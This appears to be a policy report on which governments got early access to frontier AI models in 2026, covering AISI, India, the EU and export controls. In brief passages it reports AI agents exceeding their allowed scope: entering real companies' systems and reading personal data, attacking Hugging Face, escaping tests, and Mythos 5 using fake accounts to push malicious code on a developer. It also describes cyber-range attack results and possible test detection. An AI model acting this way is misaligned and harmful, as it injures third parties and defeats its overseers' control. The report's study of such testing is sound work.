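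Six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Australia that centres on the country's AI Safety Institute. The company will share its findings on new models' capabilities and risks, and take part in joint safety evaluations. The evaluations could happen before or after release, but they would at least give Australian officials a reason to ask about models still in development. Rwanda may not have asked for anything similar, since its stated priorities were health and education.

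India has a growing partnership like Rwanda's. On 3 December Anthropic said it would open a laboratory in India in early 2027, where a few local engineers will apply its existing Claude models to public services. The first projects could include government portals, such as those for paying property tax, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services*. The Indian government won't learn anything from this work about the next Claude model before customers get it, though the work may well be more useful to most Indians than a safety test.

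Banks and infrastructure companies can get access to a model that the public lacks. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it didn't name the new members' countries. The Financial Times listed 14 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*. India was the only lower- or middle-income country on the list, and no African or Latin American country appeared. The list was incomplete, since Anthropic had said "more than 15 countries", but the missing ones could be just the United States and Britain.

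### India's unfinished institute

In 2024 some people in India doubted that the country needed a safety institute. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) discussion wrote that sceptics saw such institutes as rule-making bodies and feared "yet another extension of the regulatory state". The government announced an institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities, research institutes and companies would take on projects for a central body.

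Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said "We'd like to work with India on testing and evaluation of models" at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley, according to Hindustan Times' *Keen to collaborate with India on safety, testing, says Anthropic CEO* (2026). He gave no date and didn't say whether he meant unreleased models. Sunak's 2023 announcement was almost as vague, but Britain was already setting up a taskforce to do the testing.

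India's technology ministry advertised for a director in May. In October, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported that the institute still awaited its "formal constitution", although 13 research projects were under way in the wider programme. When it announced the laboratory in December, Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute "once it becomes operational", according to Business Today's *Anthropic to set up applied AI lab in India by early 2027*.

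By October the offer had led to talks, according to *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, published in The New Indian Express by B. Ravindran, who heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Jayat Joshi, who co-founded the Secure AI Futures Lab. They wrote that Anthropic's head of policy in India had spoken of discussions with the ministry about making models available to the institute for safety testing. They welcomed this but wanted an official agreement and a way to verify what the company provided.

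### India waits seven months for Mythos

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met officials and banks in April to discuss the threat from Anthropic's Mythos model. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reports that she said the technology ministry was talking to Anthropic, the US government and the companies testing the model. The ministry was therefore asking Washington for help with a commercial product two months before the American export order.

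Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reported on 5 June that several Indian agencies had received Mythos through Project Glasswing, including CERT-In, the national team for responding to cyber incidents. But S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's top civil servant, was still asking for access in July. The report may have been premature, since new members had to pass Anthropic's security checks first, or the agencies may have lost access after the order of 12 June.

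The order changed what India wanted from Washington. Krishnan was there in late June for a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries working on AI supply chains. He asked for reliable, long-term access to models such as Claude, the news agency ANI reported in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (ANI, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cut-offs".

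The Indian government said that the US had pledged to keep access open, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026). American officials were more cautious in public. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told ANI that the two countries were working through the complexities of releasing such models (Open Magazine, *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*). The US lifted the export controls on 30 June, but two weeks later *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) still described American restrictions as a hurdle.

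Meanwhile, CERT-In tested Indian systems with the models it had. Krishnan estimated that those models could do 60–70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). IANS later reported the figure as 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, which is a different claim. Either way, the missing 30–40% could matter a lot. In AISI's simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 73% as many steps as Mythos Preview on average, but it never took over the network.

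CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November, about seven months after the launch. In The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, a senior official said the agency was keeping its experiments small and controlled to avoid exposing sensitive data to a model on someone else's servers. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency expects to widen the tests gradually if they prove useful.

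The official had good reason to be careful. In June the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations", as The Indian Express noted. If the report is right, CERT-In would be showing possible weaknesses in Indian systems to a company that also helps a foreign intelligence agency break into networks.

Brazil was still asking for access to Mythos in September. Folha's *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reported that authorities in seven Latin American countries, including Brazil, had found it difficult to get the model. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper. These governments were asking for a model already under restricted release, so their difficulty is weak evidence of whether either company would have let them test one before release.

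### Does the exclusion cause harm?

The network's joint tests provide some evidence that safeguards are weaker in less-tested languages, such as Kiswahili. The gap was modest, and the tests used older models, so they don't show how large the gap is in the newest ones.

A government can look for such gaps once a model is on sale. Officials in Nairobi, for example, need only a subscription to send it harmful requests in Kiswahili. Early access would let them do this before anyone else could exploit the answers, and while the developer might still be willing to delay the launch.

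At the New Delhi summit, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian companies signed voluntary commitments to evaluate models in more languages and cultural settings, according to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026). The companies choose the languages, the tests and the models. The published wording mostly concerns how well AI works for people around the world, so a company could meet the commitments by measuring translation quality without testing any safeguards.

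A stronger argument for defensive access is that banks in Mumbai and São Paulo use the same operating systems and web browsers as banks in New York, so they are exposed to the same flaws. JPMorganChase could start searching its systems with Mythos in April, while Indian agencies were apparently still asking for it in July. An attacker with a similar model would have found it easier to attack the banks that were still waiting for access.

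In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, disclosed that several developers had told it about AI agents that had entered Indian companies' systems during research and evaluation. According to Ravindran and Joshi, the agents found exposed passwords and settings and used them to read business records, including personal data. None of the affected organisations seems to have noticed. CERT-In did not name the developers, but The Indian Express identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI.

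Pre-release testing probably would not have prevented this. The agents got in through carelessness with passwords, which CERT-In could have looked for without a frontier model. The bigger gap was in notification. Since 2022, Indian rules have required organisations to report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, but this does not cover incidents they never notice. Ravindran and Joshi want to extend the duty to the developer whose model got in, which would not require government access to the model.

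The June export order is weaker evidence of harm to the Global South in particular, because Germany suffered equally. An opinion article, Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, itself complained that Washington had treated Indian banks and Kenyan hospitals no differently from German universities. The order also came only three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so few institutions anywhere could have come to depend on the model.

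Many of the complaints from Indian officials and researchers are about who writes the rules. After the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said India and other countries should be "part of this consultation process through which the regulations come up". Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at an initiative of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, warned that India could become a "rule-taker". In *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, published in Hindustan Times, he argued that India has a voice in most forums where standards are emerging, but that "a voice without evidence carries little weight".

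Britain's experience supports his argument. The country has no developer as large as OpenAI, yet it coordinates the international network, and other countries' institutes use its testing software. Britain probably gained much of that influence by testing models that other governments had not seen.

### Finding people to run the tests

In October, the institute that was supposed to test unreleased models for India did not formally exist. Chaudhuri wrote that no Indian body was dedicated to testing the models that reach Indian users. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". Chaudhuri said work on Indian benchmarks was under way, so Vatsa may have meant that nobody had finished one.

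This explains why Anthropic had not started testing with the institute, but India may still have people who could do the work. CERT-In had tracked down a criminal campaign that used AI hacking tools against Indian targets, so its staff could plausibly test a model's hacking abilities. A small team could also start with a narrow subject, such as checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Tamil or Hausa. That takes fluent speakers and some knowledge of the danger, but not the secret files that make nuclear testing so difficult. Both languages have tens of millions of speakers, so fluent speakers should not be hard to find.

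Most countries in the Global South have fewer specialists and less money than India. If a small government has only a handful of security experts and its hospitals still run unpatched software, testing frontier models might be a poor use of those experts' time.

### The risk of leaks

The damage a leak could do depends on what the tester receives. CERT-In uses Mythos on outside servers, so the model's weights never reach India, and a careless or dishonest employee could leak only passwords or the model's answers. Anthropic already takes that risk with about 200 organisations, and in April it was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access.

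A version with reduced safeguards is more dangerous, because anyone with stolen login details could ask it for help with a weapon, so there is good reason to give it to very few institutes. But a government that wants to test refusals in its own languages needs the ordinary version, which the developer is about to sell to everyone. A leak from that testing would mainly reveal the launch date and how good the model is, which matters to competitors but hardly justifies excluding whole continents.

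American officials may instead be concerned about links to China. They objected to a South Korean company's supposed Chinese links, and many governments in Africa and Latin America buy Chinese telecommunications equipment. A developer might expect Washington to raise the same objection to those governments, even if the model stayed on American servers.

### Can everyone else use published results?

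AISI's results for Mythos Preview are public, and its estimate that the model could attack weakly defended systems applies to Nigerian companies as much as British ones. The defensive advice that followed was mostly standard, and a government that hasn't yet acted on it would gain little from measuring the threat again.

The benefit depends on what the testers publish. In May, News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported how many evaluations CAISI had completed, but not which models it had tested or how they had performed, because CAISI hadn't disclosed this.

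Published results also depend on what the testers chose to examine. AISI's hacking tests used simulated company networks and did not cover the payment systems of India or Brazil. Similarly, when a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in Linux, the update reaches everyone, but members have less reason to examine software that an Indian state government wrote for itself. Old systems are also a problem, especially in banking, because their makers may no longer issue updates.

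### Which remedies include a model

| Proposal | What it would provide | Access to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by the international network | Shared methods and tests in more languages | Probably only published models so far |
| Anthropic's talks with India | Safety tests by an Indian institute | Yes, if they agree, but perhaps not before release |
| An India–US "trusted corridor" | Dependable access to American frontier models | Yes, mainly to use them |
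| The New Delhi commitments | Usage data and tests in more languages by the companies | No |
| A regional testing institute | A shared team for several countries | Only if a developer consents |
| The UN scientific panel | Expert assessments of the evidence | No |
| The UN dialogue on AI | Discussion among governments | No |

*Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) proposed the corridor in May, before the export order showed how suddenly Washington could cut off access. The corridor might have spared India some of the uncertainty that followed, but it would not help Brazil or Kenya. It would also formally recognise that India needs the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

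A regional institute could ease the shortage of specialists. Several African governments, for example, could share one team through the African Union and offer developers a single contact. But they would have to agree on who could see the results, and the institute would still have to persuade a developer to take part. Chaudhuri hopes that India's institute could set benchmarks for developing countries. Amodei said at the summit that practices from India have often set a standard for the Global South. An Indian team could share its methods, but it would have no particular advantage in judging answers in Hausa or Brazilian Portuguese.

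Institutes without access might find it easier to write tests for institutes that have it than to gain access themselves. Kenya could send AISI a set of Kiswahili prompts and marking instructions, and AISI could run them on an unreleased model and return the scores. No new organisation would handle the model, so the risk of leaks would hardly increase. Kenyan officials couldn't follow up an odd answer themselves, and the developer would have to let AISI share the results. But the officials would learn before the launch how the model performed on tests written for their own country.

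The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and its dialogue on AI in 2025, and neither can require a company to provide a model. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to Ravindran and Joshi, the brief found that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. It also found that the evidence was spread across several organisations, so no single company's logs could show the whole attack. Governments without a testing institute can use such findings to ask developers better questions, but the brief came out about two months after the attack.

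Governments could also require testing by national law. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the Indian testing company AiEnsured, wants a regulator with "the power to demand testing" and to delay an unsafe release (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). India has so far relied mainly on existing laws, but its technology ministry plans to publish a consultation paper on AI regulation. India is the second-largest market for Anthropic's chatbot after the United States, so leaving over a testing requirement would be expensive for the company. Rwanda, with about 14 million people, would have much less bargaining power if it passed the same law.

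## September to December 2026: Britain loses early access and regains it

Britain had the deepest known early access to American models of any foreign government, but it could not rely on keeping that access. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small set of approved organisations without first giving it to Britain's AISI.

The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Anthropic did give the model to comparable American organisations, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. CAISI is the obvious candidate, though TNW doesn't name it in its summary.

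This seems to be the first time Anthropic kept a major model from AISI before launch since it began sharing models early on a regular basis. The newspaper also called it the first time any developer had done so, which isn't quite right. Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in 2025, and Anthropic itself had reportedly not yet shared a model early as of April 2024.

AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same day, as a partial substitute. Fable 5.1 probably shared an underlying model with Mythos 5.1, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had, but its stronger safeguards would have hidden much of what Mythos could do.

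### What Anthropic and AISI said about it

Anthropic didn't explain the decision at first. Mint, summarising a Politico story of 24 September, quoted the company as saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That restriction would also explain why ENISA didn't get the new version, but the statement doesn't show whether Anthropic or the US government imposed it.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He wrote that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He added that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

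He seems to have been suggesting that missing an update such as 5.1 would do AISI little harm. An institute with limited staff has to choose which models to test, and a new version of one it already knows may be a low priority. But without the model, AISI couldn't measure how big the update was and had to rely on Anthropic's account.

The letter was unusually frank. Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, and in January a member of parliament asked which other developers had done the same. Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". Parliament was also having trouble reaching AISI. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had not been confirmed after almost two months. It isn't clear whether his letter about Mythos went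 to this committee.

Another possible reason for caution about sending AISI a stronger model was an incident in its own testing. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. On 1 October AISI described security changes it had made to its testing since then, and said that work remained.

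This motive is a guess, because neither Anthropic nor any official is known to have given it as the reason. Anthropic's models had also broken out of the company's own tests, so it had little ground to object. OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, was still willing to share GPT-6 Astra with AISI.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. In a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, a British official confirmed the request. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

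The timing was awkward for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York. He had argued there that AISI should play a leading part in AI regulation and safety, and that Britain could act as an "honest broker" between other countries. He had met President Trump two days before the story appeared. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

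None of these accounts dates the request, so it is hard to connect it to Mythos 5.1. If ONCD asked before 1 September, the request could explain why AISI never got the model. If it asked later, Anthropic either acted on its own or followed an earlier understanding with the government, perhaps from the talks that ended the June export order. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House's decision had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But he placed that decision in September, and Anthropic released the model on 1 September.

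It is also unclear which models ONCD had in mind. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By the time Politico published, AISI could have used those models as an ordinary customer. But the request could still deny it access before launch and any reduced-safeguard versions, which only the developer can supply.

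Butcher called the request an order and a ban, but the other accounts describe it as a request. Nobody has reported a legal letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Anthropic still had good reason to comply, because the commerce secretary could reimpose the June controls if the company broke its commitments to the government.

### Was this always the policy?

The senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

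AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't disprove this. The official may have meant only that the US government tests each model before its allies do, and American testers could have finished with Astra before OpenAI gave it to AISI. Neither government has published the dates of its tests, so outsiders can't check.

The word "every" is much harder to defend. In April, AISI had probably run an early snapshot of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, when no American agency is publicly known to have run the model. In June, AISI's staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, although the administration says it was trying to get Anthropic to delay that launch. If the US had a rule that Britain must wait for American testing to finish, it did not work in either case. In 2024, under President Biden, the two countries' institutes tested new models together.

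The policy may have been real but only a few weeks old. In early August, companies reviewed the government's draft framework for vetting models. The White House did not publish the draft, so it could have contained a rule about allies. If so, GPT-6 Astra would have been one of the first models it covered, and the official's statement would be roughly true of the late summer but misleading about the years before. Bloomberg described the request as a change of American policy.

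### Fears of protectionism and calls for a law

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they saw as falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, also expected the shift to go further, writing that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to TNW, he reasoned that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

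Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". He said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, a developer that shows a model only to the American institute gets a weaker test. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain instead and suggested it would get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". American frustration with Britain's online safety rules had already helped stall the two countries' technology deal, but no official is known to have connected those rules with AISI's access.

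Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent safety testing mandatory.

British ministers had been inconsistent about whether to require testing before release. When an MP asked about it in mid-2025, Feryal Clark, then a minister, answered that the government would bring forward AI legislation. In April 2026, when an MP asked about independent assessments of AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use.

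A legal power to demand models might not have got AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The European Commission faces much the same gap. A law that also applied to unreleased models could leave a company choosing between a British demand and an American request to refuse it. A legal power would have helped more with a developer that was merely reluctant, as Google may have been in 2025.

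In early September, the British government tried to reassure people by pointing to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. After Politico's story, it said that AISI was still working closely with American officials and with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard. The government did not deny in either statement that AISI had lost access to something, or promise that AISI would receive the next model.

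AISI could still work with what it already had. On 28 September, four days after the story appeared, it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unrequested attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### The October reversal

The Daily Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give AISI early access without going against the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

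According to Butcher, the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan for the change, which it said covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. September's reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI. The lobbying may well have worked, but there are other possible explanations. For example, American testers could have finished with the models, which would have ended the wait on ONCD's own terms.

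Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper stories. The request had probably been in force longer, since ONCD must have made it before Politico heard of it. For Mythos 5.1, 40 days passed between Anthropic's release and the Telegraph's report.

The reversal allowed developers to share their models with Britain but did not require them to. It also left open whether American testers would still go first, and no published terms would prevent the White House from making the same request again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer count on privileged access. They suggested that it also help British companies that test AI systems and do more research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions.

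Narayan planned to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He was due to announce measures that included tighter rules for operators of critical infrastructure, who would have to report AI-related security breaches. Butcher's account doesn't mention a requirement for developers to submit their models.

### What AISI found with the Astra models

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed.

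Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, an American security company. Earlier AISI simulations contained a route planted for the attacker to find, but this one did not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

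The network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. AISI told them to obtain a scrambled copy of the research section's main administrator password, which an attacker can often use in place of the password itself, and gave them no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

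| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which explains the word "completed". Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a small sample, compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded, so the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

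The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told The Guardian.

These costs cover only the tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million for new input and $40 per million for output, so the run would have cost at least $585 at those prices. Most of the tokens must therefore have been text that the model had already processed, for which OpenAI charges 40 cents per million. A criminal couldn't simply buy this attack for $168, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

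AISI listed several other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- The testers had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.
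- A mistake in setting up a router let the models reach internal systems directly from their starting machine.

The router mistake is the most important of these. AISI had meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but the mistake let them skip that step. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but much less about whether they could get in. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test both starting positions.

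AISI treats its results as a minimum because the model could achieve more with better tools, a larger budget or a human steering it.

The NCSC published its own response at the same time. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. He said companies should treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and repair exposed systems within hours instead of days.

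### Did AISI have GPT-6.2 Astra early?

AISI probably tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Diario TI reported that the tests ran from 10 to 13 November and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. The article relies partly on other outlets, and no other account of the tests gives those dates. The dates are plausible, since twelve runs with a median length of about 15 hours would fit into four days if AISI ran several at once.

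If the dates are right, OpenAI resumed sharing unreleased models with Britain within about a month of the American reversal. The British government would have known what GPT-6.2 Astra could do a few days before customers got it. The public, including the companies Haigh was advising, learned this about two weeks after the launch.

AISI needed OpenAI's help even for tests after release, because it couldn't have bought a copy of either Astra model with the cyber safeguards switched off.

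### No sign of a new Anthropic model

There is no public evidence that AISI has received an unreleased Anthropic model since the October reversal, or that it has ever had Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2. AISI's most recent known work on an Anthropic model, published on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software developer during the institute's own test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both compared Mythos 5 with newer models, which behaved better, but they disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models had detected the test. The newer models could already have been on sale, so the comparison doesn't show that AISI had early access.

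Mythos 5.2 had probably come out by mid-November, since OpenAI was by then comparing its models with Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for "vetted organizations" through the company's verification programmes and does not mention AISI. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of hacking scenarios, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and AISI has published nothing to compare them with.

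This silence is weak evidence that Anthropic was still withholding its models. Narayan had said in January that the government would not comment on what AISI was testing, and the institute sometimes publishes weeks or months after a test. But by early December there was at least one report that OpenAI had resumed sharing, and none that Anthropic had.

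## Why developers give some governments access and not others

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it let Britain test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but not the European Commission, or why it kept Mythos 5.1 from the same British testers that September. OpenAI has said more about its reasons, but mostly in documents that also promote its products. Most claims about the two companies' motives come from politicians, analysts and unnamed officials.

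### What the companies have said

OpenAI says it shares its hacking models because defenders need them. In its cybersecurity action plan, from around the end of April, OpenAI wrote of putting "advanced capabilities in the hands of trusted defenders at every level" and described a threat to "the United States and its allies". A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) called the aim "democratizing AI-powered defense". IAPP reported that George Osborne, who made OpenAI's offer to Brussels that month, said the company wanted Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure to be "properly defended".

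These are reasons to give a hospital or a power company a tool for finding flaws. They don't explain why a government should see a model before release, or why one government should see it before another.

Anthropic has mostly pointed to the US government when discussing access. When it released Mythos 5.1, it said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access" to more partners at home and abroad, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In July, Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, told a European Parliament committee that Anthropic was working with the US government on a "sustainable framework" that would make access more predictable for customers and governments, White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

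The company was apparently more direct in private. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported in early June that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. European officials then spent about a week talking to the US administration, and Anthropic's offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, came at around the same time. That is roughly what one would expect if the company had told the truth rather than made an excuse not to share. It also suggests that the US government had a say in access before the export order of 12 June.

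Some members of the European Parliament thought Anthropic wasn't interested in them. In May it had declined to meet them and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, and in July it sent Greenberg in place of its head of public policy. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, said it was clear that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". The company may well have given the Parliament a low priority, but by mid-May it had met the Commission four times in a month, according to El Heraldo's *La UE presiona a Anthropic para acceder a Mythos*.

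### The tester's abilities

Companies may prefer skilled testers. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) describes how Britain's AISI recruited them. The government offered technical experts double the usual civil service salary by counting the cost as research and development, and it set up a faster way to approve new posts. Technology specialists at the EU's AI Office had one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. The office had been advertising for a lead scientific adviser since late 2024 and still had none in April 2026.

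Farrell compared how Britain and the EU responded to Mythos, but did not claim that the differences explained Anthropic's choice. He was impressed that AISI published its tests within six days of the announcement. But AISI had probably been running an early version of the model before the announcement, so its speed was partly a result of its early access and can't explain why AISI received that access.

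AISI's work in 2025 is better evidence. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws that year, and free help of this kind gives a company good reason to invite the same people back. But skill can't explain why AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1, because AISI had not become less competent over the summer.

A government tester may also have secret knowledge, which is clearly why Anthropic relies on America's nuclear security agency, the NNSA, to test its models on nuclear weapons. Secret knowledge explains less well why developers choose some foreign governments over others. AISI can consult Britain's intelligence agencies, and the Commission has nothing comparable, but Germany and France have intelligence services too, and neither country is known to have run Mythos in April. AISI's published tests also used simulated company networks, which private security companies can build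 too.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that the EU had been left out because it had not invested in the computers needed to analyse a model like Mythos, El Heraldo reported. This seems wrong for ordinary testing, where the model runs on the developer's servers and the tester only sends it prompts. AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulation probably cost about $2,000 in tokens, judging by the median of $168 per run. Groothuis would have a better case if the Commission wanted to run a copy of the model on its own machines.

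The developer may also be short of computing capacity, which might explain why Anthropic started Project Glasswing, its programme for companies repairing their software, with only about 50 organisations. But Anthropic was giving those members up to $100 million in free use, so adding one more agency would have made little difference.

### Regulators and leaks

Unlike AISI, the AI Office can fine developers. On 6 May its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August, IAPP reported. A cautious lawyer at Anthropic might therefore have advised against letting the Commission run Mythos, since anything officials found could become evidence in a later case. Supplying the model to a European body might also have strengthened the argument that Anthropic had put it on the EU market, which would have created legal duties.

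This is a guess, since Anthropic has never said so. OpenAI faced the same regulator and still offered the Commission a model, which counts against the guess, but OpenAI had less to lose. European companies including Deutsche Telekom and BBVA were already using GPT-5.5, according to Raconteur, so OpenAI probably had duties under the AI Act regardless of what it showed the Commission.

Anthropic eventually gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, which can't fine it, less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. This would be consistent with trying to avoid the regulator, but also with wanting a cybersecurity agency to join Anthropic's software repair programme.

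Others say Anthropic was afraid of leaks. In May, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) told journalists that the company had not given the EU access "due to fear of potential cyberattacks". The university gave no source. A person close to the June negotiations told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access" in Europe, which suggests the Europeans also saw security as a real issue. The Europeans may also have wanted to protect their data from Anthropic. In July, Sioli said the Commission's new plan on AI and cybersecurity offered a "blueprint" for organising access and choosing "trusted users", which might reassure a developer worried about who would use its model.

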